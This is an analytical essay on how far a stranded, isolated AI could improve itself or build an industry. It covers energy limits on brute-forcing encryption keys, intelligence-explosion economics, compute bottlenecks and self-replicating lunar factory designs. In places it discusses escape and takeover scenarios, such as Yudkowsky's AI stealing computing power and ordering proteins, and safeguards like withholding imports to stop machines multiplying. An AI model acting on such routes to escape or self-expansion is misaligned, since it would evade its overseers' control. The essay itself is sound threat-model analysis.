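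Lloyd doubts that anyone could build such a machine. He also considers one made of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus, which could still perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. These bounds are too high to help us much in predicting what an AI could do if it were limited to the chips it already has. They are more useful for identifying tasks that no computer could perform.

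### Trying every key

One such task is finding a secret encryption key by trying every possibility. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Suppose that testing a key requires erasing only one bit, far fewer than any real test needs. At Landauer's limit, the stranded AI would take about 155 million years to try every key on 200 watts. On average, it would find the right one in about half that time.

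On a perfect computer, however, the whole search needs about 10¹⁸ joules, which the world's power stations generate as electricity in about three days. So the 128-bit key is out of the stranded AI's reach because its panel supplies only 200 watts, and a more intelligent agent using the same method on the same panel would do no better.

Trying every value of a 256-bit key would take about 3.3 × 10⁵⁶ joules, nearly three trillion times the energy the Sun will emit over a lifetime of ten billion years.

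This calculation doesn't apply to every computer, because Landauer's limit covers only the erasure of information. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can carry out any computation in steps that lose no information. Lloyd describes the energy for each step as borrowed from a battery and returned when the step is complete. In practice the computer loses some of that energy correcting errors. Such a computer could test keys with much less energy than the figures above, but it would still need time. At one operation per key, the ultimate laptop could try every 128-bit key in less than a trillionth of a second. For a 256-bit key it would need about seven billion billion years, nearly 500 million times the age of the universe.

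A better method would help more. In 1996, Lov Grover found one that lets a quantum computer search 2¹²⁸ keys in roughly 2⁶⁴ steps, which would still take about half a million years at a million steps a second. An expert might also find a flaw in the cipher that makes most of the search unnecessary. Nobody has proved that the standard ciphers have no such flaw.

Intelligence also helps unusually little with key search, because ciphers are designed so that a nearly correct guess looks no better than a completely wrong one. Most practical problems allow partial progress to be checked, as when someone making an arrow tests each step. The example therefore shows that a superintelligence couldn't compute everything it might want to, but it doesn't show that the tasks a castaway faces are beyond a small computer.

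### Better software on the same chips

The stranded AI can't make its chips run more operations per second than they were built for, but it can try to achieve more with each operation. There is good evidence that software leaves a lot of room for this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) reports that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700.

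That is an average improvement of about 2.5 times a year, but the people who found these improvements had ever more chips to test them on. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms for the early stage of training have improved by about 2.5 times a year for the largest models and only 1.5 times a year for small ones. If that is right, an AI with one computer would gain less from the same discoveries than a company with a data centre, because many of the best discoveries help only in very large models.

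Yudkowsky's main contribution to this subject is *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which examines what happens when each improvement helps an agent make the next. Its central quantity is the return on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much better at thinking an agent becomes when it spends its thinking on improving itself. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Physicists described the reactor by *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. When *k* is below 1, any burst of neutrons dies away. Enrico Fermi's team raised *k* to 1.0006, and the neutron count then doubled every two minutes until they shut the reactor down.

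Suppose the AI's first round of rewriting raises its score on a test by 10 points, and each later round gains *k* times as much as the one before. The total gain stays below 20 points if *k* is 0.5 and below 100 if *k* is 0.9. If *k* is 1 or more, the total has no limit, at least until the AI runs out of improvements to make.

Yudkowsky describes three broad possibilities. In an "intelligence fizzle", steady gains require exponentially more work, so an agent that puts in *w* units of thinking gets back log(*w*). With *w* = 1,000, the agent gets 6.908. If it adds that to its thinking and tries again, it gets 6.915, and further rounds barely change the result. In an "intelligence combustion", AIs gradually speed up a world economy that they share with billions of people. In an "intelligence explosion", an AI improves itself so quickly that it doesn't need to wait for new chip factories.

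Only the first and third are possible on the island, which has no world economy to speed up. Even Yudkowsky's intelligence explosion relies on things the island lacks. His AI buys or steals much more computing power on other people's servers, and when the easy gains run out, it emails laboratories to order custom proteins. An isolated AI could do only one part of this, rewriting its own software.

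Yudkowsky's evidence for an explosion is also partly about hardware. He notes that evolution didn't need exponentially more time to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* than it had needed for the previous stage. But human ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size between *Australopithecus* and us, and an agent on fixed hardware can't enlarge its computer. His other argument does apply to such an agent. People have never been able to redesign the low-level workings of their brains, however much science they learned, so we can't tell from human history how well that would go.

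### Whether the ideas run out

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues against the view that self-improving AI would soon be orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks the gains from self-improvement would shrink. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where people catch the easy fish first and the rest are harder to catch. A billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty drugs approved by American regulators in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Chips kept pace with Moore's law between 1971 and 2014 only because companies put vastly more money and people into the work as the productivity of that research fell by a factor of eighteen.

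Thorstad thinks that cleverer AI researchers would not change which discoveries are left to make. He grants that they could manage large bodies of knowledge better than people do, which would remove one cause of falling research productivity. But once they had made the easy discoveries, they would still have to look for hard ones.

He adds that a single component that can't be sped up limits the whole process. If an AI makes nine-tenths of a process instantaneous but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Cunningham and colleagues describe how the same limit could apply within an AI's own program. If two necessary parts each use half of the program's computing, perfecting one of them at best doubles the program's overall efficiency. Some parts are also already close to their maximum efficiency. A routine that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can't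 become more than twice as fast on that chip.

Thorstad's least convincing argument is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites work on chess, Go, weather forecasting and other fields in which exponential growth in computing produced only linear gains. For chess and Go, those gains are in Elo ratings, which are logarithmic. An extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating the same opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. It is unclear whether ratings or odds are the better measure of intelligence.

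Thorstad also invited his opponents to name a plausible measure that rises exponentially, and there now is one. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For the leading models, that length has doubled every four to seven months. But computing power also grew exponentially over that period, so the trend doesn't show what would happen on fixed hardware.

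Thorstad has a stronger argument against the philosopher David Chalmers, who suggested that more intelligent designers always produce proportionally more intelligent machines. Chalmers's example is Alan Turing, whose small advantage in intelligence over an average person enabled him to produce the computer. Thorstad replies that Turing was working when almost all the discoveries in his field were still to be made, so they were easier to make.

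Falling productivity need not stop self-improvement, because the researcher also improves. The outcome depends on whether it improves faster than the problems get harder. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) tries to measure this for AI using a return, *r*. Each time the total research done so far doubles, the amount of research that AIs can do on the same chips doubles *r* times. If *r* is above 1, each improvement adds more than enough research capacity to offset the greater difficulty of the next. Tadepalli's central estimate is 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52.

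The speed of improvement depends heavily on where *r* falls in that range. Suppose the stranded AI does all of its own research, duplicates no work, and takes a year to double its efficiency the first time. Each later doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before it. Becoming about a thousand times as efficient requires ten doublings, which take a little under three years if *r* is 2.52, a little over eight years if it is 1.07, and about 3,600 years if it is 0.45. One year for the first doubling is also optimistic for an AI with one computer.

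Tadepalli's second condition is that AI must take over further research tasks fast enough that the remaining human tasks don't hold it back. With computing power and the number of human researchers both fixed, 49% of his simulations end in a self-sustaining acceleration. The second condition wouldn't matter for a superintelligence that could do every research task itself. A weaker AI on an island would be worse off than one in a company, because it would have no human colleagues to do the tasks it couldn't. As in Kremer's O-ring model, a single necessary task that nobody can do stops the whole effort.

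Existing estimates of how fast AI software becomes more efficient differ by a factor of ten. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the true rate would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about whether an acceleration occurs. Research does get harder, as Thorstad argues, but nobody yet knows whether it gets harder quickly enough to prevent an acceleration. All these simulations also omit one possible obstacle, the computing power needed for experiments.

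### Thinking and experiments

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which uses a lot of computing power. If better ideas can make up for fewer tests, an AI can improve rapidly on the chips it has. If they can't, extra thinking soon stops helping. Kording and Marinescu's formula for a whole economy can represent both cases:

*Y* = [*aP*^ρ + (1 − *a*)*I*^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here *Y* is the pace of software progress, *P* is the computing available for experiments, *I* is the amount of thinking, and ρ measures how readily one input can replace the other. Suppose the inputs have equal weights (*a* = ½), both start at 1, and only the thinking then increases. If ρ is negative, *I*^ρ shrinks towards zero as *I* grows, and the pace approaches (½)^(1/ρ). That limit is 2 when ρ = −1, as in the earlier example, and 2⁵, or 32, when ρ = −0.2. If ρ is 0, the formula becomes the square root of *P* ×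 *I*, which has no limit as *I* grows. There is also no limit if ρ is positive.

| | 10 times the thinking | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| ρ = −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| ρ = 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no cap |
| ρ = 0.5 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,500 | no cap |

Even without a cap, progress may not explode. When ρ = 0, a thousand times as much thinking makes progress only 32 times faster, and the growing difficulty of new discoveries could cancel out that gain.

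Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Tom Davidson, applies the formula with ρ = −0.2. At that value, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up AI software progress only about thirtyfold. Davidson is responding to Epoch AI's argument that if computing power and thinking are complements, a shortage of computing power would stop any acceleration that came from software alone.

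A cap of 32 is sensitive to the weights as well as to ρ. The weight *a* is the percentage by which the pace would rise at the start if computing for experiments rose by 1%. With ρ at −0.2, lowering *a* from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the cap from 32 to 3,125, and raising *a* to 0.8 lowers it to about 3. Anyone who uses the formula therefore has to know which input is scarcer today, and equal weights assume that neither is.

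Fixed hardware also limits the pace of progress, though a patient agent can get a long way at a limited pace. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates how much AI progress might speed up in the year after AI takes over AI research, with the number of chips held constant. It considers a speed-up of more than three times likely and one of more than ten times possible. Without a major change in how people build AI, it rules out a speed-up of thirty times, which would let an AI company make thirty years' progress in one.

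Suppose the stranded AI has one hundred-thousandth of the computing power of a large AI company, which is a generous assumption. With equal weights and ρ = −0.2, its progress could never exceed 0.032% of the company's present pace, no matter how well it thought. In a century it would make at most about twelve days' worth of the company's progress. Nobody has tested the formula over such a range, and a very good researcher might learn a lot from tiny experiments. But if experiments and thinking are complements, a small computer seriously limits the AI's progress, however intelligent it is.

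### What the companies' spending shows

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), the best-known attempt to measure how well thinking replaces experiments, produced two opposite results. It examines how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their research budgets between staff and chips from 2014 to 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by buying so many more chips per researcher that chips took a growing share of the budget, that suggests chips can replace researchers fairly easily.

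In the first version of their paper, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity σ of 2.58. Since ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, this makes ρ about 0.61, so there would be no cap on what more thinking could achieve.

The second version counted experiments instead of raw computing power. A useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as the company's best model, and those models kept growing, so each experiment became more expensive even though computing became cheaper. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The paper's model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

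Both estimates rest on a good deal of guesswork and only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training its models. However, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not distort the estimates if the true ratio had stayed the same over the years, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

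Neither version quite describes an AI on an island. Its largest possible model doesn't grow from year to year, so its full-scale experiments don't need more and more computing, as the companies' did. Better software might even reduce the computing they need, because a test model of any given ability would take less to train. But the AI's experiments and its thinking have to share the same chips. If ρ were 0 and experiments had a weight of two-thirds, it would do best to use two-thirds of its computing for experiments and the rest for thinking.

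More spending records like these would not settle the question, because companies choose their mix of staff and chips for many reasons. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post based on work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, proposes giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing their progress. This would test the question directly, but it would be expensive for the company, which would have to limit some of its researchers' computing power.

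Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI already helps the people who build it. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. By their estimate, progress would sustain its own acceleration, without more chips or people, if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents arrived, each point has raised productivity by roughly 9%. They stress that this is a back-of-the-envelope figure and that it has been rising, so it doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. However, the figure comes from companies with enormous data centres, and an agent with only one computer on an island would find it harder to speed up its own progress.

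Even if the stranded AI succeeded in accelerating its own improvement, it might not get much better at escaping. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help an AI improve its algorithms, from broad ones, which help it do other useful things. Narrow capabilities could improve without the broad ones, because an AI can quickly check whether a new algorithm runs faster, but broad abilities may depend on data that it can't generate by itself. On the island, the AI could cut the electricity it uses per thought to a small fraction and still need somebody to fire the local clays to find out which to use for a furnace.

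## Building an industry from a small seed

The stranded AI's chips will eventually fail, and better software can't replace them. To outlast its hardware, the AI would have to make new chips from what the island contains. The main ingredient is easy to find, since silicon makes up nearly half the weight of quartz sand. But turning sand into a working chip takes many steps, and almost every step uses the products of some other industry.

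### From sand to a chip

A furnace first heats quartz with charcoal to about 2,000°C, and the carbon removes the oxygen. Each kilogram of silicon takes around 12 kilowatt-hours of electricity. The AI's panel supplies an average of 200 watts over day and night, so it collects that much in two and a half days. But it couldn't get a useful furnace anywhere near 2,000°C, because heat would leak through the walls as fast as the panel supplied it. The AI would first need a power station, with a turbine, a generator and a lot of wire.

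The furnace produces silicon that is 98 or 99% pure, but a chip needs silicon with no more than about one foreign atom in a billion. Chemical plants react the impure silicon with hydrogen chloride to make a liquid that boils at about 32°C. They distil the liquid, mix its vapour with hydrogen and pass the mixture over rods at about 1,100°C, where pure silicon deposits. Making hydrogen chloride requires chlorine, which comes from running a current through salt water, and the pipes must withstand a very corrosive gas.

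The chipmaker then melts the pure silicon under argon, a gas extracted from liquefied air, and slowly draws out a single large crystal. A saw cuts the crystal into wafers. Each wafer gets a light-sensitive coating, a lens projects a pattern onto it, and chemicals eat away the parts that the pattern exposes. The chipmaker adds traces of boron or phosphorus, lays down metal wiring, and repeats the cycle for each layer. These steps require vacuum pumps, filtered air, strong acids and very accurate motors.

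In *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?*, the space engineer Alex Ellery counts about 30 different physical and chemical processes in a modern chip factory, which costs around ten billion dollars. The island could make do with much simpler chips. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, and its smallest features were about a tenth as wide as a human hair. Copying it would take simpler lenses and fewer layers, but would still require pure silicon, chlorine, argon and pumps.

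The chain also contains loops. Refining copper takes electricity, generating electricity takes copper wire, and making accurate machine tools seems to require accurate machine tools. People got out of such loops by starting with cruder methods. For example, a machinist can make a flat metal plate without a flat surface to copy. She grinds each of three rough plates against the other two in turn, which requires abrasive grit, patience and the knowledge that the method works. Two plates can fit together perfectly if one is domed and the other hollow, but three plates can all fit one another only if they are all flat.

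### Von Neumann's machine

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked what a machine would need in order to build a copy of itself. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who took up the question for NASA, describe his "kinematic machine", which floats in a sea of spare parts and carries a tape of instructions. The machine picks up a part and checks it against the tape. If the part is the right one, the machine attaches it to the copy and looks for the next; if not, it throws the part back. Once the copy is complete, the original machine copies its instructions onto the new machine's blank tape and switches the new machine on.

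Instructions for copying a whole machine would seem to need a description of themselves, which would need its own description, and so on without end. Von Neumann's machine avoids this by using its tape of instructions twice. It follows the instructions to build the body, then copies the tape without carrying them out. Ellery notes that biologists later found the same logic in DNA.

Von Neumann proved that self-copying is possible in principle, using an abstract machine that builds its copy from ready-made parts. An industry growing from a small seed on an island or the Moon would also have to make the parts.

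A thought experiment called Project Moonbeam shows why this is difficult. An engineer has to design a colony of robots that will cover the Moon with solar panels and beam the power to Earth. After the first delivery, the colony must be able to supply everything for itself. Its robots need a supply chain that can make and repair their parts. The supply chain contains machines that also need parts and repairs, which calls for a larger supply chain. Small local problems add to the list. Nothing rusts in a vacuum, for instance, but rust-free metal surfaces can stick together when they touch. (The thought experiment also argues that machines able to rebuild themselves would drift away from the goals their makers gave them, but that is an argument about control, not resources.)

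Whether the supply chain ever stops growing depends on how many new parts each part brings with it. Suppose a machine has *n* parts, and making each one requires, on average, *r* parts that are not yet on the list. Those new parts require further parts, and the total is

*n*(1 + *r* + *r*² + …) = *n*/(1 − *r*), if *r* is below 1.

A machine with 1,000 parts then needs a factory with 10,000 parts if *r* is 0.9 and 100,000 if *r* is 0.99. If *r* is 1 or more, the list never ends. Freitas and Zachary point out that it does end on Earth, since the world's machines are all made by other machines here. They add that nobody knows how small a self-sufficient "machine economy" could be.

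### Closure

Closure is the share of its own needs that a production system can supply. Freitas and Zachary divide it into closure of matter, energy and information. A system with full closure of matter can make all of its parts from local materials, and one with full closure of energy can power all the work. Information closure means the system can direct the work without outside help. In a slide presentation, Ellery describes it as having enough memory and processing to handle a complete specification of the system. A system must also make enough of each part quickly enough, so a workshop that can make one ball bearing a month doesn't have closure if it wears out two in that time.

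Closure of matter depends on what the local ground contains. Freitas and Zachary measure this with an extraction ratio, the mass of soil a factory must process for each kilogram of new machinery. For a given element it is

*R* = *O*/(*E* × *I*),

where *O* is the element's share of the machinery, *I* is its share of the soil and *E* is the fraction the factory recovers. If an element makes up 1% of the machinery and 0.1% of the soil, and the factory recovers 93% of it, the ratio is about 11. A factory that extracts all its elements from the same soil needs only as much soil as the scarcest element demands.

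One study compared three lists of elements with the composition of lunar soil. A factory designed for the Moon, using 18 elements, would need to process 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery. The figure rose to 1,631 kilograms for a list of 28 elements that reflects what Americans consumed in 1968, and to 2,984 for 84 elements, roughly the full range that American industry uses. To get 90% of the material from the soil (90% closure), all three lists required only 2 to 14 kilograms. Most of the soil is processed to obtain the last few per cent, so designing machines without rare elements, or importing those elements, saves a great deal of work.

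### Why 99% is not enough

Engineers call the imported items "vitamins", because a system needs only small amounts of them but can't do without them. Suppose a castaway or a lunar factory has *v* kilograms of vitamins and no way of getting more. If its closure by mass is *c*, every kilogram of new machinery uses up (1 − *c*) kilograms of vitamins. The total amount of new machinery therefore cannot exceed

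*v*/(1 − *c*).

With 100 kilograms of vitamins, the limit is one tonne at 90% closure, 10 tonnes at 99%, and 100 tonnes at 99.9%.

A growing industry reaches this limit quickly. A one-tonne seed with 100 kilograms of vitamins and 99% closure can grow to 11 tonnes, which is about three and a half doublings. Raising closure to 99.9% allows only about three more doublings. To grow further, the industry would have to reach 100% closure or find a new source of vitamins. Salvaging vitamins from worn-out machines would let it build replacements and keep running for much longer, but the amount of machinery that could exist at one time would still be limited.

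Measuring closure by mass also understates the problem, because the items a factory still imports are usually the hardest to make. A factory that makes its own steel frames but imports its computer chips may have 99% closure by mass without having started on most of the steps needed to turn sand into chips.

Even an industry with full closure has to make machines faster than they wear out. Suppose its machinery takes *T* years to produce its own weight in new machinery, and each machine lasts about *L* years. The stock then grows at a yearly rate of

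1/*T* − 1/*L*.

If *T* is 5 and *L* is 10, the rate is 0.1, and the stock doubles in about seven years. If the machines last only four years, the rate is −0.05, and the stock halves every 14 years even if the workshop runs constantly. A castaway with soft iron tools that wear out quickly could be in this position.

### Three designs for the Moon

Nobody has built a self-expanding factory on the Moon or anywhere else, but several groups of engineers have designed one. The Moon has no air to burn fuel in and very little carbon, so in some ways it offers less to work with than a wooded island, but the engineers would start with modern machinery.

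Freitas and Zachary's design came out of a NASA summer study in 1980. In it, a 100-tonne seed lands on the Moon and spends a year setting itself up. Five robots melt the soil into basalt slabs for a floor. Others dig a ring-shaped pit around the site and bring soil to a chemical plant, which extracts the useful elements with hydrofluoric acid. Other machines cast and finish parts, and robots assemble them under a roof of solar cells. The completed seed is about 120 metres across and produces 100 tonnes of its own components each year.

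The study assumed the figures of 100 tonnes and one year rather than deriving them. It used 100 tonnes partly because four Apollo missions could have carried roughly that much, and partly as a compromise between earlier estimates of 15 to 433 tonnes. It used one year as a trial value for similar reasons. Freitas and Zachary call their numbers crude, and estimates of the power the seed would need range from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts. The study therefore shows that a design with these figures has no obvious contradiction, but it doesn't show that such a factory would work.

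Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2013) propose a smaller delivery in *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization*. Their first set of equipment weighs 7.7 tonnes and includes five excavators, a metal refinery, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots. It can't copy itself, so it uses poor alloys to make a second generation that is cruder than the first and 2.5 times as heavy, with machines comparable to those of the 1700s. Each later generation is more advanced. The fourth builds the machines for printing chips, and the fifth makes all its own chips.

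If the industry runs at half speed while its technology catches up, it needs 12 tonnes of deliveries from Earth over about 20 years and ends with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots. At full speed, it needs 41 tonnes and ends with as much as 40,000 tonnes of equipment. Metzger and colleagues account for wear by retiring most machines after one generation, usually two years.

This plan depends on imported electronics, which make up about 5% of the mass of the first set of machinery. At that share, 40,000 tonnes of machinery would contain 2,000 tonnes of electronics, nearly fifty times the total mass delivered under the plan. So the third generation has to make 90% of its electronics, the fourth 95%, the fifth 99% and the sixth all of them. When Metzger and colleagues ran the model without local chip production, the required launch mass grew exponentially along with the industry.

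Some of the spreadsheet model's results depend heavily on uncertain inputs. If the factory has solar power 40% of the time instead of 70%, growth falls by more than a factor of ten. If robots take three times as long to assemble each machine, the mass to be delivered rises from 41 to 83 tonnes, unless the builders accept a longer schedule. The main version of the model uses a 3D printing speed of 0.5 kilograms of parts an hour, but commercial printers at the time made only 0.1 to 0.15. At that slower speed, one generation could take ten years to build the next.

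Human operators on Earth control the robots at first, despite a round-trip signal delay of about 2.5 seconds, and the robots gradually take over. Metzger and colleagues expect that robots will eventually build chip-printing machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth. That is a bold assumption for ordinary robots. A superintelligence might well satisfy it, but would still depend on deliveries from Earth.

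Ellery instead leaves chips out altogether. He thinks that a self-copying system needs nearly 100% closure, and that the way to get it is to use as few materials, parts and processes as possible. A chip factory is far too complicated, so he proposes vacuum tubes, the glass devices that early computers used as switches. Colossus, a British codebreaking computer of the Second World War, had 2,400 of them. Tubes can also last a long time. One in a BBC transmitter ran for 232,592 hours between 1935 and 1961. *Is In Situ Electronics Fabrication Feasible on the Moon?* (2022) also concludes that making vacuum tubes on the Moon is feasible but making transistors there is not.

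The other essential part in Ellery's plan is the electric motor, since drills, pumps, lathes, wheels and 3D printers all use one. A printer that could make a complete motor could make most of a factory. The existing RepRap printer copies only its own plastic parts. Ellery's first printed motor had too much friction because the printer laid down the plastic in coarse layers. A metal version turned only about once a second. He then moved to a conventional motor and printed the steel layers of its core, but he still had to wind the wire and assemble the motor separately. In *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* (2020), Ellery still treats printed motors as the key to a self-copying machine on the Moon.

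He also deliberately keeps the factories dependent on one essential import. Making silicone plastic on the Moon takes chlorine, which is scarce there, so the factories would recycle chlorine from imported salt. People could stop the factories from multiplying by withholding the salt. This safeguard wouldn't work on an island, where factories could get salt from seawater.

| | Freitas and Zachary | Metzger and colleagues | Ellery |
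|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery from Earth | 100 tonnes | 12 to 41 tonnes | 1 tonne, as an example |
| Timescale | a year to set up, then a year per 100 tonnes | about 20 years to full closure | no fixed schedule |
| Closure | up to 100%, or 90–95% with imports | rises to 100% in the sixth generation | nearly 100%, with imported salt |
| Human supervision | none in the main design | remote control, then autonomy | as little as possible |
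| Electronics | local, with imported chips as an option | imported at first, then local | local vacuum tubes |

Ellery's design might work for a factory, but it couldn't reproduce the stranded AI. Nvidia's B200 has about 208 billion transistors. A machine with a one-watt vacuum tube in place of each transistor would need about 200 gigawatts, the output of 200 large power stations. Ellery uses small, specialised circuits instead, and one with two artificial neurons steered a robot around obstacles. An AI that built this kind of industry could have plenty of machinery and still stop running when its original chips failed.

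### What doubling does

All three designs rely on exponential growth, so an error in the doubling time matters far more than an error in the seed's mass. A 12-tonne seed that doubled every year would reach 12 × 2²⁰, or about 12.6 million tonnes, after 20 years. If it doubled every two years, it would reach only about 12,300 tonnes. Starting with a seed twice as heavy would save only one doubling.

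The way the machines divide the work makes a large difference to growth. Suppose each 100-tonne unit takes a year to build another and works alone. After a year of setting up and nine years of doubling, there are 512 units, which can produce about 51,000 tonnes a year. Growth is faster if each finished machine starts helping before the rest of its unit is complete. Freitas and Zachary calculate that such a factory could produce about a million tonnes a year after ten years and 4 billion after 18, roughly the output of all human industry when they wrote.

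Growth may slow for reasons that these formulas leave out. When factories spread over flat ground, those in the middle run out of room to expand. Unless they can send materials and machines out past their neighbours, the number of factories grows with the square of time rather than exponentially. Metzger and colleagues assume no such slowdown until industry fills the solar system. They extrapolate that energy use would triple every year, so their lunar industry would use more energy than the United States within 11 years of the fifth generation.

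### Starting from today's factories

An AI that controlled robots on Earth wouldn't need a small seed, because it could start with existing mines, power stations and factories. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026) estimates how fast an economy with AI-controlled robots could grow. He assumes that AI can do all the cognitive work people do and can operate robots, but that there is no superintelligence and no new technology. A robot that cost $30,000 and replaced a worker paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous work.

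Binder uses official tables showing what each of 402 American industries bought from the others in 2017. He applies von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which a set of industries can expand when each supplies the rest. He finds that output could double about once a year, or in well under two years if he includes construction delays. Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and because there would be no workers to run extra factories.

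That rate applies once the robots exist. Binder expects a slower start, in which electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Even that would be extraordinarily fast, because generation would quadruple in about six years. China's electricity output roughly doubled in the six years after 2002, and the world's energy use has grown only about tenfold in the past century.

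Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* similarly estimates that robot factories could initially copy themselves about once a year. It treats the reproduction rates of living things as an upper limit on how fast later machines could multiply. One reader objected that evolution probably hasn't found the fastest possible rate, so a superintelligence should be able to beat it. Binder notes that some algae and bacteria double every couple of hours, but they can't generate electricity or carry energy over long distances. Epoch AI considers such comparisons weak evidence, since nobody knows whether they apply to industry.

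Epoch AI favored detailed designs in a 2026 essay on futurism, but the only public example it could find with explicit assumptions about AI was Binder's work on energy. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, Binder starts from a solar panel's energy payback time, which is how long the panel takes to produce as much energy as was used to make it. If making a panel takes 100 megajoules and it produces 10 a day, the payback time is ten days, and an economy that ran on such panels could not double in less than about a week. With present methods, enough solar power to run an all-electric economy would take about 1.6 years to pay back the energy used to build it, longer than for any other industry he examined.

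Most of the material in a normal solar panel is there to help it survive decades outdoors. Binder replaces the panel with a thin plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre, lasts a year, and could be rolled out by farmers like sheeting. A one-year lifetime is long enough for an industry that doubles in weeks, though it would be a bad choice for a slow-growing one. After accounting for power lines, batteries, factories and delays, he finds the energy supply could double in about ten days to a month.

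The design has some weak points. It depends on a type of solar cell that no one yet makes on a large scale and a battery catalyst that has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. Binder also used Anthropic's Claude to help design the parts and estimate the size of the factories. More importantly, the result is a limit set by energy alone. The economy would grow only as fast as robots or chips if those take longer to multiply, which Binder considers plausible because their supply chains are much longer.

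Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds evidence of such a bottleneck. Robot production currently doubles about every three years and can't grow much faster until companies finish new factories. Most robot components are plentiful, but the supply of high-precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast spin into a slow, strong one, limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year. Binder expects tens of millions of robots a year within a few years of the build-out starting. The two estimates don't strictly conflict, because Epoch AI describes present supply chains and expects this ceiling to rise, but reducers would have to become far more plentiful very quickly for Binder's estimate to hold.

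Binder argues that if some tasks resist automation, people freed from the other tasks could do them. If one task in 20 still needs humans, production can grow 20-fold before it runs out of workers. This is the vitamin limit again, with human labour as the vitamin and *c* equal to 0.95. Twentyfold growth is just over four doublings, so at one doubling a year, production would reach the limit in about four years. Binder thinks this is long enough to automate the remaining tasks, but his tables can't show that.

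A reader who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder by Moorhouse (2026), thinks Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is. This criticism is fair, because Binder calculates the fastest growth the tables allow. His figures are also of little use for estimating growth from a small seed, because they describe the American economy of 2017, which already contained chip factories, chemical plants and millions of machine tools. We can't expect a 12-tonne seed to have the same doubling time.

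### The rungs on the island

The castaway's seed is much smaller still, but she has things that a lunar factory lacks, including air, wood and salt. Her first steps need only knowledge, labour and materials found on most wooded islands. Later steps depend increasingly on what is in the ground.

| Step | Materials | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Rope, charcoal, stone tools | plant fibre, wood, stone | hard stone on a coral island |
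| Pots, bricks, kilns | clay, fuel | clay on a coral island |
| Mortar | shells or coral, fuel | usually nothing |
| Glass | quartz sand, plant ash, lime | quartz, if the sand consists of coral |
| Iron tools | iron ore, charcoal | ore, though some volcanic beaches have iron-rich sand |
| Generator | iron, wire, insulation | copper for the wire |
| Vacuum tube | glass, fine wire, a good pump | metals that seal tightly to glass |
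| Chip | pure silicon, acids, argon, trace elements | fluorine minerals for etching |

An intelligent agent can sometimes find a substitute for a missing material. If the island has iron but no copper, the castaway could wind a generator with iron wire. Iron has about six times the electrical resistance of copper, so the wire would need to be six times as large in cross-section. The generator would be bulky, but it could work. A simple spark transmitter, the kind of radio that ships used before vacuum tubes, needs only wire, glass and a source of current, so making one would take far fewer steps than making a chip.

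In other cases, a material is present but too scarce for the castaway to collect a useful amount. Seawater contains only a few tenths of a milligram of copper per tonne. A cleverer castaway could recover a larger share of it, but even with full recovery she would need several million tonnes of seawater to get one kilogram.

She also can't copy her own labour. Suppose she has six hours a day left after finding food, and every 100 kilograms of equipment takes an hour of daily upkeep. Once she owns 600 kilograms, upkeep takes all six hours and she builds nothing new. NASA's lunar factory avoids this limit by building more robots. The castaway would have to start with something like a water wheel that works the bellows while she digs ore, and the wheel would need wood, rope and a stream that runs all year.

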